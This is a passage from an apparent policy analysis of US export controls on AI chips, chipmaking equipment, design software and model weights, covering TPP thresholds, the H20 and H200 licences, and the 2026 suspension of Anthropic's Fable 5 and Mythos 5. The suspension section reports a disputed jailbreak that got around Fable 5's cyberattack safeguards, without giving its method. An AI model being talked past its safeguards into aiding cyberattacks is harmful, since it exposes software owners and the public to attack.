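| Model weights | A handful of leading developers | Months, until other models catch up | Very large and immediate | Poor, because a thief can copy a file | Few, unless the developer publishes them |
| Algorithms | Anyone who has read the paper | Weeks | Very large | None | Every AI developer |

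Chips do well on the first four tests. A developer needs tens of thousands of them and wants newer ones every few years, so one successful purchase doesn't end its dependence on the supplier.

Equipment is even easier to trace. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine is about the size of a bus, and ASML's engineers install and maintain it, so the company knows where each one is and can withhold parts and service after the sale. A control on equipment takes years to have much effect, but it then affects every chip the unbuilt factory would have made. It also supports the control on chips, which raises what Chinese buyers will pay for domestic ones, by limiting how far domestic makers can respond to that demand.

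Algorithms may matter as much as chips, as Nvidia's chief executive argues, but governments have little control over them. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and developers everywhere adopted it. The EAR do not apply to published information. A company can keep a new method secret for a while, but an engineer who changes jobs can take that knowledge with her. Trade secrecy and better security protect such methods more effectively than a licence requirement.

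None of these inputs has mainly military buyers. Closed model weights come closest to passing the fifth test, because a developer's customers use the running model without ever receiving the weights.

### Design software, May to July 2025

Design software looks like an excellent target for export controls. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supplied most of the Chinese market in 2025, and no Chinese company offered a full set of tools for advanced chips. BIS had already imposed a limited control in August 2022, when it restricted software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the structure that the newest manufacturing processes use.

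On 23 May 2025, BIS went much further, telling Cadence that it now needed a licence to send design software and related technology to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere. Synopsys and Siemens received similar notices within a week. BIS used "is informed" letters, which allow it to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and privately, without publishing a rule. It cited an unacceptable risk of military use, although the restriction covered tools for almost every kind of chip, including those in washing machines.

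The timing suggests that officials wanted bargaining power. The United States had accused China of holding back rare-earth minerals after a trade truce that month. The two governments agreed on a framework in London in June, and on 2 July BIS told the three companies that they no longer needed the licences.

The restrictions lasted six weeks, too short a time to do China's chip designers much harm. Designers usually rent these tools for years at a time, so installed copies could keep working without updates or support. The effects on Synopsys, the supplier, lasted longer. It withdrew its financial forecast in May, and in September it reported weak sales of its ready-made circuit designs, partly because the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China. Its shares fell by about a third in a day. Chinese designers also learned that Washington might cut them off again, which gave them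 a reason to try domestic tools.

Software is also hard to track after a sale. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had sold design tools to the university under another name. Even a restriction on only three suppliers may therefore depend on staff in each sales office knowing who their customers are.

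### What Americans may do for Chinese fabs

A chip factory, or fab, relies heavily on people's expertise. In October 2022, BIS restricted what "US persons" may do for Chinese fabs that make advanced-node chips, even when every item involved is foreign and outside the EAR. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. Without a licence, US persons may not knowingly ship items to these fabs for use in making chips, arrange for others to ship them, or service the equipment.

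The legal basis was unusual. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control Americans' activities as well as goods, but in 2022 it allowed controls on activities only for a short list of dangers, chiefly nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. Chip factories were not on the list, but BIS reasoned that advanced chips from these factories could support such programmes, and it used the published rule to notify every American at once. That December, Congress widened the military intelligence category to foreign military, security and intelligence services, which gave later rules of this kind a firmer legal basis.

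Equipment makers responded to the rule immediately. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China until it had worked out what the rule meant, and KLA and Lam Research withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They had to consider giving up their jobs, their duties or their citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but by 2025 the company listed his nationality as Chinese.

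BIS soon explained that it did not intend the rule to cover clerical work. In October 2023, it also exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country owns a majority of the employer. The rule therefore allows an American who works for ASML to service a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese fab, though the work may still need a Dutch licence. It still bars an American employed by the fab from doing the same work, but does not bar a German employee.

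The rule caused the most disruption at the start, when Chinese companies had no replacements ready. Its effect probably shrinks as they hire other people, and they keep what American engineers had already taught them. The rule is still useful because it covers foreign equipment that US rules on goods do not reach.

### The control on model weights

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can use the finished model without the engineers, software or months of training needed to build it. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave closed weights, which developers do not publish, their own entry on the control list, 4E091.

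It set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the individual calculations computers perform while a model learns. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 of these a second. If the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a developer needs about 29,000 of them for 100 days to reach the threshold.

Published weights were outside the EAR altogether. A closed model was also exempt if it had been trained with fewer operations than the largest open one, since there is little point in withholding a model when buyers can download a stronger one. In early 2025, the best-known large open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 threshold. If a developer had then published a model trained with 3 × 10^26, closed models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would have become exempt too.

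A developer could also escape the control by publishing the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so officials have to act at an earlier chokepoint. But Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. It is also unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless.

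The control on model weights (4E091) would mainly have affected companies that wanted to place their weights in foreign data centres, since thieves would not apply for a licence. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to cover training on rented computers. It told providers to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train a model covered by 4E091 for a company headquartered in certain countries.

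Compliance with most of the rule was due on 15 May 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster). By then the department had used export controls on AI models much more drastically.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

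*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement that emerged in 2026 a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. Days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could also stop a release.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's two most advanced models. The restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

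The two sides disagree about the danger. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, a trusted partner showed officials a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, and Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model (summarised in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing its models kept little from attackers, because they could use a competitor's.

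The department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). DW reported that he then lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

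The episode put pressure on companies to follow the executive order's voluntary pathway. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration reportedly completed its framework in August without publishing it, so developers outside the process cannot tell which models it covers. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

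### The disputed legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

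Lawyers dispute whether the EAR cover AI models. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might qualify, for example if they help someone use attack software that the EAR control. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers.

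It is even less clear that using a model counts as an export. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

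The department might answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unpersuasive. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the EAR do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

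The order was also much broader than the stated risk. Lutnick feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but his order applied equally to people with no such ties, such as a Canadian accountant. BIS had often sent such letters about chip exports to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

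In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. Even if section 744.22 does not require a review, section 4817 may still require one.

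Enforcing the entry for model weights would not have solved these problems, because it covered the weights rather than answers from a running model. The order is easiest to defend when applied to foreign employees who could handle the weights, and hardest when applied to ordinary customers. No court decided the matter. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned.

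### Training compute as a dividing line

A future control on models would need a way to identify the dangerous ones, and the threshold of 10^26 training operations now looks like a poor choice. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that many recent gains have come from better algorithms.

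Entry 4E091 would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. It would have caught OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which used about 9.4 × 10^26 operations according to an Epoch AI estimate that Our World in Data published. A fixed threshold favours efficient developers, whose models may be just as dangerous. The entry might still have caught Fable and Mythos, the two models that the government cared about most. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another user noted that Anthropic said "most", so these two may have used more operations.

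McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June. That would cover more models, but the gain would be temporary. If the operations needed for a given level of ability fall as fast as Amodei guessed training costs were falling, a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025 would need only 10^25 about twenty months later. This lower threshold is also harder to enforce, since about 2,900 H100s could reach it in 100 days.

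Officials could instead measure what a model can do, though McCandlish recommends doing this alongside measuring training compute. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Tests of dangerous skills are more direct, but someone has to run them on each model before export.

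The disclosure is a weaker argument against controlling chips, because a country with more chips can apply the same efficient methods on a larger scale. Chips are also easier to classify than models, because an exporter can work out a chip's rated performance from its specifications before shipping it. Developers usually keep their models' training figures secret, and Epoch has no estimate for about half of the notable models in its database.

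## Setting a performance threshold for AI chips

Regulators have to decide which of the dozens of figures on a chip's data sheet to measure, and how high a chip may score before its seller needs a licence. BIS set such limits in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2026. It measured computing speed each time but changed the second measurement, from the links between chips to the density of the silicon and then to the speed of the memory. Much of this history results from Nvidia designing chips that fall just outside the current limits.

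### Total processing performance

AI models do most of their work by multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate and by convention count it as two operations. A chip typically performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a plain count would make the same chip look twice as fast at 8 bits. Total processing performance (TPP) corrects for this by multiplying the speed by the length of the numbers:

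TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, added up over all its processing units. Data sheets normally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations already, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length to get the TPP. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If the TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

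The exporter also has to use the right speed from the data sheet. Nvidia advertises the H100 at up to 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that speed applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a model because they are zeros. The EAR use the speed without skipping, about 989.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its 2022 formula after companies complained that the word "operations" had no agreed meaning. The 2022 version also took the bit length from the longest input or output. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so on a literal reading the A100 would have scored about 10,000. BIS considered publishing a guide to the calculation but decided to simplify the calculation instead. In 2023, after working with a technical advisory committee, it took the bit length only from the inputs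 to the multiplication.

TPP mainly measures how useful a chip is for training. Training a given model takes a certain number of operations, so doubling the TPP of every chip roughly halves the training time, provided nothing else leaves the chips idle.

### The 2022 line: speed and links

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips must constantly exchange results, and slow links between them are one reason they sit idle. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore set two tests in October 2022. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it scored at least 4,800 on the early version of TPP and could exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. The A100 just met both tests, with a score of 4,992 and a rate of exactly 600 GB/s.

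A chip that fell below either threshold escaped the control. Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 GB/s, kept its computing speed the same and sold it in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100 to make the H800, which needed no licence even though it had more than three times the threshold TPP. A software lock on the links would not have been enough, because BIS had written the rule to cover any chip that was "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s.

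The slower links hindered training somewhat, but engineers could work around much of the problem. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software it had written to keep the chips computing while data moved between them. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that chips the first rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did.

### The 2023 line: speed and density

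BIS responded by removing the link test from 3A090, which brought the A800 and H800 under control on computing speed alone. (It told one commenter that it had kept the test, but the new text of 3A090 contains none.) It then had to deal with smaller chips. A buyer who could not get one powerful chip might buy several weak ones and join them together, so BIS added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

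A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the upright kind used since roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation. Dies made with older, planar transistors don't count, so a designer can't lower the density by attaching a large, cheap one.

The rule combined the two measures in two tiers:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
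- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density threshold covers small chips that can be combined to match a larger one. Eight of Nvidia's L4s, which are small data-centre chips, have nearly the TPP of one H100. A single L4 has a TPP of only 1,936, but its die measures about 294 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.6 and it falls under 3A090.a.

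In practice, the lower tier means that a data-centre chip made from a single die must stay below a TPP of 2,400 to avoid the controls. At 2,400, a chip escapes the tier only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Lithography machines can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. A chip just below 2,400 needs a density under 3.2, so even a chip this slow needs a die of about 750 square millimetres, close to the largest that can be printed.

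BIS set looser rules for the lower tier because it thought only a well-resourced buyer could train large systems with such chips. Sellers could ship them to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first and BIS raised no objection within 25 days.

Gaming chips also perform many multiplications, so BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that makers neither design nor market for data centres. Exporters of faster gaming chips could use the notification procedure. Nvidia's RTX 4090 card was above 4,800, and the company made a slightly slower RTX 4090 D for China.

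### The 2026 line: speed and memory

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the earlier thresholds for needing a licence and added higher limits to determine which chips above those thresholds could get case-by-case review for sale to China. A chip is eligible if its TPP is below 21,000, its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter meets the rule's other conditions. DRAM is a computer's main working memory, and HBM is the fastest common kind. Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can exchange data with all of its DRAM.

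BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below the threshold. It seems to have chosen the TPP limit to fit the MI325X, which is only 82 points below it.

The new policy also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment to China. For its earlier thresholds, BIS relied on the highest speed the maker claimed in a manual or brochure.

### Eight chips against the three lines

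The table applies each set of limits to every chip, including chips not yet on sale when BIS wrote the rule. The speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations a second and come from the makers' data sheets. Multiplying them by 16 gives the TPP. The density figures for the MI325X and B200 are approximate because they use estimated die areas of 2,400 and 1,600 square millimetres.

| Chip | Speed | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 tier | 2026 limits |
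|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Meets both | 3A090.a | Below both |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Escapes on links | 3A090.a | Below both |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Meets both | 3A090.a | Below both |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Escapes on links | 3A090.a | Below both |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Escapes on TPP | Neither | Below both |
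| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Meets both | 3A090.a | Below both |
| MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | About 9 | 896 | 6,000 | Meets both | 3A090.a | Below both |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 22 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Meets both | 3A090.a | Above both |

The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is the only chip here that exceeds the 2026 limits. The H20 is the only one that falls outside both tiers of the 2023 controls.

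### Designing just below the line

Nvidia made the H20 for China in response to the 2023 rule. It kept the H100's large die but cut the computing speed by 85 per cent, leaving a TPP 32 points below 2,400 and a density just under 3.2. Two sister chips also fell narrowly outside the controls. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, which is too low for any part of 3A090 to apply.

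Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, calls this "the typical game" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Any published threshold gives chip designers a target. A company that designs to it is obeying the law, and its new chip may be much worse than the one it replaces, as the H20 is for most training. Whether the threshold has failed depends on how useful the permitted chip remains, and the H800 remained far more useful than the H20.

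The January 2026 rule makes it harder to design chips that fall just under the threshold in two ways. According to its summary, the policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Exports of a product to China also can't exceed half of what American customers have bought, measured in TPP, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. Without these conditions, chipmakers could easily design around the new performance limits. For example, a chip with one of the B200's two dies and half its memory would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, both below the limits.

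### Memory and the running of models

Heim points out that Nvidia gave the H20 the best high-bandwidth memory then available, because the 2023 thresholds did not limit memory. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, which matters a great deal for inference (running a trained model).

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each weight. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100's limit is about 48. For both chips, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the H20 is 19 per cent faster at this task even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

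The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once, because a chip can read the weights once for all of them but must perform more operations for each additional user. On the same simplified assumptions, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed at a total of about 2,100 tokens a second. The H100 overtakes it above about 44 users and, with enough users, can produce nearly seven times as many tokens a second. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives similar figures for light loads, with the H20 producing 20 per cent more tokens a second than the H100 at its peak and taking 25 per cent less time between tokens when it handles few requests at once.

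How much this matters depends on the purpose of the control. Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that the H20 is a chip for deployment rather than development. He thinks earlier American policy aimed to stop China from building its own frontier AI but not from growing in general, so banning inference chips would send a different message. If the aim was to stop frontier development, a threshold that limits TPP and ignores memory is defensible. It is much less defensible to someone who, like Patel, worries about how many copies of an AI hacker a country can run.

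The line between deployment and development has also blurred. To train a model to reason, developers now have it write huge numbers of practice answers, then reward it for the good ones. Writing those answers is inference, so a chip with fast memory and modest TPP can contribute to training too.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This closed the gap for a time, but BIS imposed the requirement by letter, and the published text of 3A090 still had no limit on a processor's memory bandwidth.

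### Many weaker chips

A buyer needs about 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. Those chips take up more space and use nearly four times as much electricity at their rated power. Splitting a model among more chips also requires more communication between them, though the H20 handles this well because Nvidia left its links at the full 900 GB/s. A buyer with enough money and electricity can accept these drawbacks. Huawei has done something similar with its CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. It outperforms a rack of 72 Blackwell chips but uses about four times the power.

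According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were due to receive more than 1.3 million H20s worth over $16 billion. Those chips would have about the same combined TPP as 194,000 H100s. IFP adds that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility that trained a large model.

A density threshold does not prevent this, since it only stops buyers from joining small, efficient chips. As a backstop, the EAR separately control supercomputers, defined as systems that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or half as many 64-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a few houses. About 4,500 H20s would be enough at their rated 32-bit speed. IFP thinks Tencent's facility very likely broke this rule, and the one where DeepSeek trained V3 probably did too. But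 like other end-use controls, this one depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans.

### A fixed line in a fast industry

BIS set the threshold at 4,800, which is 96 per cent of the A100's TPP but 13 per cent of the B200's. A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter relative to the best American chip as chips improve, and it starts to cover goods that nobody meant to control, such as gaming cards. BIS exempted slower gaming chips in 2023 partly because it expected this problem to grow.

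Officials have also had to raise older thresholds as computers got faster. The EAR limit exports of powerful computers based on the whole machine's speed, and in 2023 BIS raised that limit from 29 to 70 trillion weighted operations a second. Asia Society argues that static thresholds in fast-moving industries soon become outdated and force officials to rewrite the rules repeatedly. It recommends regular updates and a standing body of technical advisers.

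A fixed threshold still makes sense when the amount of computing needed for a dangerous use stays the same. If engineers need a certain amount of computing to simulate a warhead, they will need the same amount next year, and a faster chip from Nvidia is no reason to sell them more. The argument is weaker when the rival can make chips above the threshold. Huawei rates the Ascend 910C at 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 12,800. A limit of 4,800 can no longer keep such chips out of China, though it can still reduce how many China has and how good they are.

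### Using several measurements

The obvious way to cover chips like the H20 is to measure memory as well as computing speed. Fast memory then counts toward the threshold even if the processor is slow, so a designer can't make up for cutting one feature by improving another.

Whether a chip must meet every test or only one matters as much as the number of tests. In 2022 BIS required a licence only for chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement with the A800 by changing one feature. If meeting either test had been enough, the A800 would have needed a licence. The 2026 policy is stricter in this respect, because exporters get the easier review only if the chip is below both limits.

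The strict version catches more harmless goods. Network switches move data extremely fast but do very little of the arithmetic that AI needs, and BIS had to explain in 2023 that it did not mean to control them. Each added measurement also needs a threshold, which will eventually become out of date, and its own definition. Under the January 2026 rule, for example, when a processor reaches memory through its links, the exporter must count that bandwidth as either memory or link bandwidth so that it isn't left out of both totals.

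### Moving the line

A sliding threshold could rise as the best American chips improved. For example, exporters could be allowed to sell China chips with up to 45 per cent of the TPP of the best American chip. With the B200 as the best, the limit would be 16,200 and the H200 would qualify. When a chip with twice the B200's TPP came out, the limit would rise to 32,400. Companies could plan around such a rule, American firms would keep some sales, and the best American chip would keep the same proportional lead over the best that China could import. But China's computing power would grow with each release, regardless of what that allowed its military to do, and a national-security limit would in effect depend on Nvidia's product schedule. This is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

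The other option is to tie the threshold to China's best chip. In August 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which the United States would allow exports only of chips that were at most marginally better than the best one China could make in commercially relevant numbers. Officials would measure TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, and rely on an annual assessment by the intelligence agencies.

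Under this threshold, Chinese buyers would have little reason to prefer a domestic chip, and the United States would give up little of its lead in chip quality. The committee hoped this would keep China dependent on American hardware while still limiting its most advanced AI. Chipmakers would also find the threshold hard to design around, because a chip that excelled on one of the four measurements could be restricted for that alone.

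Identifying China's best chip is difficult. On the roadmap that Huawei published in September 2025, the successor to the 910C, the Ascend 950, had a lower TPP of 8,000, although one version had faster memory. The H200 has 24 per cent more TPP than the 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth, so officials could call it a marginal improvement or a large one depending on which measure they used. They would also need to know how many chips China makes and how many work properly, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to hide or exaggerate these figures. If the assessment were secret, exporters would struggle to predict next year's limit.

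The most serious objection is that a Chinese company that can make a good chip only in small quantities still gains a great deal if it can buy a million similar ones. The committee recognised this and paired its threshold with a limit on China's total computing power.

### Capping total computing power

A cap on total computing power directly addresses the concerns of those who want the United States to keep a general lead. If every chip counts towards the total, chipmakers can't avoid the cap by designing chips below a performance threshold, and buyers can't avoid it by joining weak chips together. The House committee proposed a cap of 10 per cent of American computing power.

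Officials would first have to estimate both countries' totals, including chips China had made, smuggled or rented abroad. If China can already produce about a tenth of the American amount, as the estimates Patel cited suggest, its own factories could use up the whole allowance. The United States could then sell China no chips without exceeding the cap, and the committee would have to give up either the cap or its hope of keeping China dependent.

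A cap on the total also needs a unit. The 1.3 million H20s on order equaled 194,000 H100s in total processing performance (TPP), but about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. A cap measured only in TPP would encourage buyers to choose chips like the H20, so officials would need separate totals for computing speed and memory bandwidth, or an agreed way to combine them.

BIS has used aggregate limits more narrowly. Since November 2026, for instance, a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s, has applied to data centres that serve Chinese companies. The January rule's limit of half of American purchases is easier to administer than a national cap because a company can take the figures from its own sales records. But the limit applies to each product separately, so each additional eligible chip adds another allowance. It also counts sales since the product's launch, so the allowance grows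 as long as Americans keep buying.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the initial allowance at up to 900,000 H200-equivalents and expects it to grow by about 150,000 a quarter before levelling off. IAPS equates the initial allowance to about two years of Chinese production, but the output range it cites, roughly 227,000 to 606,000 chips of the H200's generation a year, implies one and a half to four years. Even one and a half years of production would be a large addition, and the initial allowance would have more than four times the TPP of the H20 order that alarmed IFP.

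## Deciding who may buy: licence terms for the H20 and H200

Exporters must apply for a licence to sell chips above a performance threshold, but the licence policy determines whether they get one, for which buyers and on what terms. That policy can matter more than the threshold. The H20 fell below every published limit on AI chips, yet from April 2025 Nvidia needed a licence to sell it to China. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and was above the limits from its launch, but by May 2026 BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of them for Chinese buyers.

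### The H20 and the 15 per cent

According to Nvidia, officials justified the April 2025 licence requirement by the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had built up stock that it could hardly sell to anyone else, and it took a $4.5 billion charge. In mid-July it announced that the government had assured it that it would get licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the change to that summer's trade deal over rare-earth magnets, so officials seem to have bargained with access to the H20 much as they had with access to design software a few weeks earlier.

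John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role in the rise of PRC AI companies like DeepSeek", according to Wccftech. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s, so his point probably applies more to running models than to training them.

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had persuaded him to accept 15.

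Critics called this a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read the clause strictly, and in 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exports because Congress had set it as a share of the cargo's value rather than by each exporter's use of the harbours. A share of revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act also bans fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

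The government could answer that the companies agreed to pay, but that argument is weak if BIS would otherwise have refused the licences. It could also point out that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped directly from there to China never leaves an American state. This might defeat the constitutional objection but not the statutory one, because the ban on fees covers every licence under the Act. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to sue but had little reason to do so.

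The payment also fits poorly with a security purpose. Taking 15 per cent of the price does not reduce any danger that H20s in China pose to the United States, and if they pose none, it is hard to see why Nvidia needed a licence. A fee makes American chips more expensive relative to Chinese ones, but it also gives the government a financial interest in granting licences.

By late August officials had published no regulation requiring the payment, and very little money was at stake. Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, 15 per cent of which is about $7.5 million.

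### Half of American purchases

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China, and posted that 25 per cent "will be paid to the United States of America", as ArcaMax reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the detailed terms in January. BIS can still refuse a licence to an exporter that meets the terms, and it presumes denial if the exporter neither supplies the required certifications nor commits to supplying them before shipment.

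The first condition caps exports of each chip model at half the amount that American customers buy for use in the United States. This serves BIS's aim of keeping China's computing capabilities below America's, but only for that model. American customers can also buy Blackwell chips, which Chinese customers cannot.

This condition is fairly easy to check. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has shipped, and BIS can compare the figure with the company's accounts. The weak spot is the phrase "end use in the United States". Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and to cloud companies that operate worldwide, so it may not know whether a particular chip ended up in Ohio or Malaysia. An exporter that counts chips of uncertain location as American is allowed to export more.

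### American orders and foundry capacity

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer for use in the United States. The condition covers orders for any of the exporter's advanced-node chips, so Nvidia would break it if selling H200s to Tencent delayed an American customer's order for Blackwells to use in Texas. The rule allows for normal lead times.

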